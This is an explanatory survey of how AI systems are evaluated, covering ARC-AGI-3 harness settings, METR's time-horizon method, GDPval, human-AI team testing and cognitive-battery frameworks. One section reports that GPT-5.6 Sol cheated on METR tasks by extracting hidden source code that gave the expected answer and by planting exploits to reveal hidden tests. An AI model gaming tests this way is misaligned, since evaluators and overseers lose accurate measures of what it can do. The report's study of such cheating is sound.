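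In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) raised a different problem. OpenAI's models reason privately before they act, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products. One retains the reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises the record when it gets too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

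Chollet largely accepted this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if they were available to all users of a company's API, the interface through which outside programs run its models. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies' models could make comparisons unequal, and asked for the settings and costs to be reported clearly. (The article's own comparison of Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2% is also unequal, since Sol played the public games and Opus 5 the semi-private ones.)

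ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained private reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI.

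Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Small differences between settings are weaker evidence, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%).

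According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI, or artificial general intelligence, should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 and cites the 99.9%.

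They define the system being tested differently, a choice that also affects batteries of human cognitive tests. In the Standard harness, the system is the model plus its visible notes, so deciding what to write down is part of the test. OpenAI also counts the software that preserves the model's reasoning, because it trains and sells its models to work that way.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI's side here. The human testers kept their thoughts between moves, and they would surely have done worse with only their notes. Unlike a hand-built harness, the adapter supplies no strategy for the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules. We can reasonably credit the 99.9% to Astra as OpenAI deploys it. However, ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't check how Astra used it.

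ARC Prize's position is stronger for comparisons between models. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fairer comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. A further experiment let Astra write and run its own code. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools.

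Estimates of the human score also differ. Alberto writes that people "reliably score >90%" on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but a low average is plausible because someone who finished every level with one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score only 44%. Astra may therefore have beaten the average tester even with the Standard harness.

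Astra is more efficient than people by the measure ARC Prize chose, but it costs much more. At maximum effort with the Standard harness, it cost about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What a chosen gap can show

ARC-AGI's designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and a critic can object that this guarantees a gap. Someone could similarly test people on ten-digit multiplication without paper and report that they score close to zero. A launch score of 0.50% is therefore weak evidence of a model's overall ability. For example, Sol scored 7.8% on these games, although OpenAI credits it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem.

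The gap between people and machines at launch doesn't have to last, though. People score 100% because ARC Prize removed games that people couldn't finish. The selection didn't fix machines' scores, which rose within six months. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also warns that a definition of AGI built so closely around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence.

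*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) defends the selection by arguing that such tasks identify what AI still lacks. This makes sense because ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A single counterexample refutes a claim about "any skill", so the designers can fairly look wherever they expect to find one. By the same logic, a high score can't establish the claim. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It said at launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI, so critics can't fairly accuse it of moving the goalposts after Astra's result.

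The defence works only if the gap comes from a missing ability, and part of Sol's gap came from a harness that discarded its reasoning. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats ARC accuracy and human action counts as diagnostic references, not definitions of reasoning. It suggests varying a puzzle so that the rule either stays the same or changes, and checking whether the solver's behaviour changes with the rule. Claude's rule about the second smallest number would probably fail such a test if the colours had new codes.

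Now that Astra has nearly closed the gap, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people don't find either easy, so the designers may need a different rule for choosing tasks.

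## Time horizons: human working time as a ruler

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from nearly zero to nearly 100% in six months, and a benchmark that close to its limit can't register much further progress. It also can't show how far a 2026 model is ahead of a 2019 model that would score zero on it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, therefore measures progress by how long skilled people need to do a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

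This is task-by-task evaluation, with the tasks ordered by how long they take people. The horizon measures human working time, not the model's. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements.

### Timing the tasks

The first version had 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest were 66 single steps of software work that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours. Examples include repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script to convert data (56 minutes). The other seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering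 problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

To time the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same software environment as the models and earned bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person succeeded in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours. The researchers collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves. In RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours, and a model passes if it matches their average score.

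Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t the task's length in human time, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, p is one half. This is the curve from item response theory, with no allowance for guessing and with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Because METR fixes the difficulty beforehand, a model's horizon doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

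### Five hours or 27 minutes

METR's first figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so (289/27)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.58. For an eight-hour task, (480/289)^β is about 1.35, so the curve predicts a 43% chance of success, compared with 95% for a two-minute task. Each time the length of the task doubles, the odds of success fall by about a third.

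Opus's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. If it instead failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, as the model in the Tower of Hanoi calculation did per move, then with the same 50% horizon it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 93 minutes. The real figure is much lower, which suggests that tasks that take humans equally long differ greatly in difficulty for the model.

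In METR's tests, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether it succeeds on a two-hour task therefore depends a lot on which task it is, not just on chance.

The curve is also unreliable far from the middle. Taken literally, it gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that level because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

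### The record and its ceiling

| Model | Year of release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which was less than the uncertainty in the estimates. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

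Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days with the enlarged suite and 109 days with the old one. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the rise between them steeper. The mix of tasks therefore affects the trend, much as it decided which side was "superhuman" in the invented example of easy and hard items.

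The suite soon ran short of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR had increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite has few tasks around that length or longer, so the result depends heavily on them and on the assumed shape of the curve.

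In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

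### When the trick is literal

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of some of its tests, which is not what people meant when they called Deep Blue's chess a trick. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

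Sol's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos by that rule. The rule makes sense for judging whether Sol delivers what someone asked for, but it probably underestimates what Sol could do, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates Sol's ability by crediting it with work it never did. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long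 tasks that would have been most informative.

METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, partly because of benchmark scores OpenAI shared and partly because of the long-term trend. Using the trend this way is reasonable, but it means the judgement can't also count as evidence for the trend.

This charge of trickery is easier to settle than most, because the obstacle to measuring Sol's ability is a set of known loopholes. Evaluators can close them and run the tasks again, as Firestone recommends for other obstacles. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, which evaluators could test by changing the wording and rerunning the tasks. Finding a way into the hidden tests takes skill with software, though not the skill the task was meant to measure. The cheating is also a reason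 to supervise the model closely.

### Is a slow task a hard one?

A more basic objection is that human time may be a poor measure of how difficult a task is for a machine. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) observes that AI systems fail at some simple spatial problems that people solve in almost no time, but can quickly do some things that would take people extremely long. For example, a computer can add up a million numbers in a moment, which would take a person weeks by hand.

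METR excludes some of these cases by requiring that a task can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For the rest, it can cite its data on software tasks, where human time predicts models' average success rates well and different models tend to succeed on the same tasks.

Human working time predicts difficulty for AI better at some task lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' results and human time together, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than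 going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

One likely reason is that the time people take includes reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer. In recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, these steps took between 25% and 75% of the time on tasks of five to 15 minutes. Two such tasks could differ in length mainly because one had longer instructions.

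Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. So METR's chart seems to rank the systems and show their progress on these tasks very well, but a "minute" doesn't represent the same amount of difficulty at every point on the scale.

The objection is stronger outside software. METR found only a weak relation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. So even if human time measures software tasks well, a model's horizon on software can't be treated as its horizon in general.

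### Whose working time?

Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repair jobs from METR's own code, and the contractors took between five and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 didn't complete it once in about 30 attempts, which is surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one.

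METR accepts that its horizons correspond to the work of someone new to a project, such as a freelancer or recent hire. It tries to limit the problem by choosing tasks that need little background knowledge. The choice of people affects the growth rate less than it affects the horizons. If every human time were 18 times too long, the horizons would also be 18 times too long, but they would double just as often. Correcting the error would make any forecast date later by about four doublings, or a little over two years at seven months per doubling.

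That reply works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined several other problems with the human times. For example, METR ignores failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But METR may have assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether that changes the trend.

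People also fail tasks, which complicates direct comparison with models. By METR's own method, the people it hired would have a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, though METR paid them for up to eight hours a task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. That is plausible, and defenders of models make the same kind of excuse when they blame a failure on the test. So a model with a two-hour horizon hasn't clearly beaten or lost to the people who supplied the times.

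*Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found that such problems are common. Romero and colleagues cite this review as a source for three faults in human baselines: small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different items, and no report of the uncertainty. The human baseline for the reading test BoolQ had the second fault. Wei and colleagues propose a checklist for designing a baseline, recruiting and testing the people, and reporting the results.

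METR does well on parts of this. It describes the people it hired, and they generally had the same instructions and tools as the models. Its main weaknesses are the estimated times for long tasks and the habit of treating every human time as exact. (Romero and colleagues value METR's use of human units but object that its sample is narrow, and would tie scales to the world's population instead.)

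### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program marks nearly all of them. The environment doesn't change while the model works, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. Most jobs are not like this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. They found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance improved at a similar rate on tidy and messy tasks. This supports the trend, although even the messier tasks had to be tidy enough for a program to mark.

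OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) uses human experts instead of automatic marking. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations contributed tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that product with a model's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with experts rating its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

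GDPval's percentages differ from METR's because they measure how often a model's work is at least as good as one professional's, not how the model's success changes with the length of the task. Because ties count in the model's favour, a second professional who was exactly as good as the first would score above 50%. Experts mark the work, so GDPval can include tasks that no program could mark, but presentation may sway them. The model also gets a complete brief, so it doesn't have to find out what the client wants, which is a large part of many jobs.

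The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers evidence from actual use. He cites data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on real work inside those companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. These data are direct evidence about jobs and a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of an employee's work. They are less useful for measuring how fast ability grows, because employees choose what to hand over to the models and may choose harder work as models improve.

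METR's November update moved in the direction Naam wants. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the more creative tests. Newsroom America explains that developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on work where a program can check the answer, such as coding and maths, but that this is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Time horizons measured on tasks that a program can mark may therefore overstate progress on other work, and adding longer tasks of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

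### Evaluating people and AI together

All these measures have the model work alone. In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) think this is the wrong main target. They argue that developers build what benchmarks reward, so testing whether AI can do a task instead of a person encourages systems that replace people. Models also earn no credit on such tests for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. They cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which making a model more accurate on its own could make the team of person and model less effective, because people found it harder to predict when the model would be wrong.

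The proposed first experiment uses real problems from public software projects. Programmers would work alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI that does its part separately, and the AI would also work alone. Researchers would measure the quality and speed of the work, whether people accepted the AI's suggestions when they should, and how well they programmed without it afterwards. The last measure matters because a tool could raise output while its users lose the skills to check that output.

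The obvious objections are that testing people is slow and expensive, and that the results are noisy because people differ in skill and some are much better than others at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose three levels of testing to keep this manageable. Developers would test every model alone, use simulated people to improve the design, and bring in real people mainly when a system is close to release. They admit that simulated people are likely to miss factors such as tiredness and bias, and would not let simulations replace the final test with real people.

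They also accept that some questions require testing AI alone. METR wants to know whether a model could carry out long projects, including dangerous ones, without help, and a human-AI team's score can't show that. A company deciding whether to give its programmers an AI assistant instead needs to know how much faster or better they would work with it, which a model's time horizon doesn't show. The claim that benchmarks push developers towards replacing people is about economics, and the paper argues for it but doesn't test it directly.

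Evaluators already mix human and AI performance. The people who set the human scores on RE-Bench could use AI tools, so the human baseline partly measures people working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that Anthropic's reports on how customers use Claude include the longest tasks completed in real sessions. Users in those sessions choose suitable tasks, correct the output and do some of the work themselves, so the task lengths reflect what the user and Claude can do together.

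## Human cognitive test batteries: general intelligence in ten parts

A model's time horizon is a single number, so it can't show which abilities the model has and which it lacks. Psychologists usually want to know this about the people they test, so they use batteries, which are sets of separate tests for memory, reasoning, perception and other abilities. Two recent proposals apply this approach to AI. Each divides general intelligence into ten parts taken from research on people.

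In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They divide these abilities into ten parts based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The paper calls CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

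### How factor analysis finds abilities

CHC theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a method for explaining why some test scores rise and fall together. Suppose psychologists give a thousand people tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. People who do well on one test tend to do fairly well on the others, but vocabulary goes most closely with general knowledge, and rotation with folding. Factor analysis accounts for such patterns with a few hidden factors. In the simplest version, a person's score on test *i* is

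Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level of the factor, and λᵢ is the test's loading, which is how strongly the score depends on the factor. αᵢ is a constant, and εᵢ covers everything else that affects the score. On a standard scale, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations.

Together, many such studies produced a hierarchy of abilities. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating shapes, cluster into broad ones, such as visual processing. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and in the theory a general factor, *g*, at the top of the hierarchy accounts for this.

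Factor analysis can only detect abilities in which people differ. Healthy adults differ in how well they remember last week, so memory shows up as a factor, but they can all remember some of it. The theory therefore never had to account for someone who is excellent at mathematics but can't store any new memories, which is roughly how Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-5.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 out of 100

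Each of the ten components is worth ten points:

| Component | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
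| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and 12 of those points came from seeing and hearing (ten in the visual and auditory components and two in working memory). GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it could not earn those points however well it reasoned about text. A well-educated deaf adult would also lose most of the auditory points, but few people would conclude that she was less generally intelligent.

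A zero doesn't always mean complete inability either. GPT-4 scored zero on theory of mind, which counts here as part of reasoning, although it had done as well as people on false-belief tests in James Strachan's experiments. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably set a stricter standard.

The battery is a list of task descriptions, not a fixed dataset. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best questions available at the time, so developers can't simply train on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different scores. The top of the scale represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the battery, and isn't based on a measured sample of people. Many people with university degrees would probably fall short of it.

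### Workarounds for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI systems often use a strength to work around a deficit, which they call a "capability contortion". Their main example is the use of working memory in place of long-term storage, which relies on a large context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A programmer can put all the code for a large project into the window, and the model can then answer questions about it without having learned anything lasting.

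Their other example is a search tool. Models often invent facts, and developers reduce this by having them look things up before answering. Hendrycks and colleagues think this hides two weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no lasting, updatable store of its own experiences.

They don't count a workaround as the ability itself, for practical reasons. Very long contexts, for example, are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. Someone who mistakes the workaround for the ability may expect AGI too soon.

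Evaluators can test these predictions by giving a system a job that lasts for weeks and checking whether it forgets things or becomes much more expensive to run. If it does either, the workaround is worse than a good memory. If it does neither, critics would need to name something else the system can't do, because otherwise they are relying on the human template.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term storage might be an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They don't insist that this memory work like a human's. They seem to object less to add-ons than to systems whose experience changes only the text they receive.

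### What the average hides

The total of 57% doesn't show that one component score is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% overall with a zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired by "amnesia". They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants to change the total itself. An ordinary average lets excellent mathematics make up for a missing memory, whereas human abilities depend on one another. Fourati uses the generalised mean of the component scores s₁ to sₙ:

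Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean is zero however good the other nine scores are.

Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one in a million, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure depends heavily on the replacement value. Using a value a thousand times larger would double the result, and using one a thousand times smaller would halve it. Fourati prefers to average Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. This average is less sensitive to the replacement value, and GPT-5 would still get about 22% with a true zero.

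The choice of mean also affects how much an improvement raises the overall score. If a new model scored 30% for memory storage and otherwise matched GPT-5, the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%.

Fourati is right that a missing ability can ruin a task that needs it, but not every zero is that serious. GPT-5 got full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm or musical judgement. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within the auditory component, GPT-5's auditory score drops from about 60% to nearly zero, although someone who wants an interview transcribed wouldn't care about the rhythm test. Dividing abilities more finely tends to produce more zeros, so a score calculated this way can fall even if the model hasn't changed.

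Some people also have severely uneven abilities. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events. He needed care for the rest of his life, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. An ordinary average of his abilities would understate his impairment, while a geometric mean would reflect little of what he could still do.

Fourati supports the 24% by noting that it is closer than an earlier GPT-5 total of 58% to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test memory over days or weeks.

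### DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that existing efforts don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They chose their own ten faculties from a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers left speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they would measure it for every faculty.

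The evaluation has three stages. Evaluators first test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private and vary in format and difficulty, and each should target a particular ability. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty.

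The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues say a system below the human median on any faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. They say a system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.

This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because few people are above the median on all ten faculties. Only one person in 1,024 would be if the faculties were unrelated, and about one in 11 if every pair had a correlation of 0.5. By this standard, most people in the sample have significant weaknesses too. That may well be true, but a system could fall short of the standard and still have a better profile than most people.

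Percentiles also depend on how much people differ. Suppose nearly everyone scores between 98% and 100% on a simple perception task. A machine that scores 97% would rank below nearly all of them, although it rarely makes a mistake. And once a system beats everyone, its percentile can't show by how much. Scales that don't depend on who is tested, such as those of the ADeLe method, avoid both problems.

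The profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues didn't think existing benchmarks were good enough to produce real ones, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Do stored notes count as memory?

The DeepMind framework asks what a system can accomplish, not how. It also tests the whole system, including built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues argue that developers often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be impossible to separate, and that a score for the bare model wouldn't show how the product performs. They admit a drawback: the intelligence they attribute to a model then depends on the harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. (ARC Prize's two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra raised the same question.)

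Suppose an assistant saves notes on each conversation and searches them during the next one. Its user mentions an address on Monday and asks for it on Thursday, and the assistant finds it in the notes.

Burnell and colleagues define memory as the ability to store and retrieve information over time, and judge it by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. They say the division into short-term and long-term memory describes human brains and may not apply to AI, so they take no position on how a system should store information. Notes built into the assistant should therefore count as memory.

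The case is less clear if the notes are an outside tool. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a test of historical knowledge in which the system can search the internet, so the test measures only how well it searches. They say people in the comparison should at least get the same tools. But if everyone had a notebook, nearly everyone would know the address on Thursday, and the test would no longer measure memory.

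Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a workaround. They acknowledge that developers can adapt search tools to private documents, but say that such a tool still retrieves facts from a database and can't replace an integrated memory. But one of their example tasks is recalling an address, so a grader who went by the tasks alone might give the assistant points for storage that, judging by their discussion, it shouldn't get.

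Recalling the address is a poor test of this, because a database can do that easily. A better test would be whether the assistant applies a preference that nobody asks about again. If a client says in March that she dislikes pie charts, a good colleague will still avoid them in June without being reminded. To do the same, an assistant has to realise that an old note might be relevant before it will look for it. Hendrycks and colleagues include this kind of task, requiring a system to apply preferences "consistently and unprompted over time". An assistant that did so for months would be using its notes for much of what people use memory for.

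An assistant with perfect notes might still not get better with practice. Burnell and colleagues score that improvement separately, as learning, so the assistant could do well on memory and badly on learning.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

DeepMind held a competition with Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, to fill the gaps in existing benchmarks. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced prizes of $200,000 for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants could submit tests from 17 March to 16 April.

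Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, was one of the winners in the executive-functions track. One of its designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In a farming game, the player can gather resources or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, but decided that it had to finish what it had started and kept building.

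In a battle game, the player has to discover which creatures do well against which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept testing the others. By the time it was ready to commit, around turn 13, the rules had reversed. The designer attributes this to both poor working memory and poor flexibility, which shows how hard it is to follow DeepMind's advice to isolate one ability. Only five people tried the battle games, far fewer than the framework requires for a human baseline, and all five found the games trivial.

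The designer doubts that the scores predict performance on real work and doesn't know whether the prompts drew out the models' best performance. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking people's test results to their professional success, but little such evidence exists for language models.

Information about the rest of the results is less reliable. An opinion piece on a trade site, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also repeats complaints from readers of the forum Hacker News that another winning entry was AI-generated, but doesn't verify them.

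### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to AI with attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Psychologists choose test items and decide what a score means by studying how a particular human population answers. The same score may mean something else outside that population.

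To compare two groups fairly, a test needs what psychometricians call measurement invariance. Using the symbols from factor analysis, the condition is

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

This means people with the same level y of an ability should have the same chance of each score X, whichever group g they belong to. An English vocabulary quiz fails this condition as a test of intelligence if some test-takers are still learning English, because they will score lower than equally intelligent native speakers.

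Researchers can check part of this by estimating the loadings separately for each group. In people, a test of repeating digits can be useful evidence about reasoning because the two abilities vary together. If they don't vary together in language models, a model's perfect score on the digit test is not evidence of how well it reasons.

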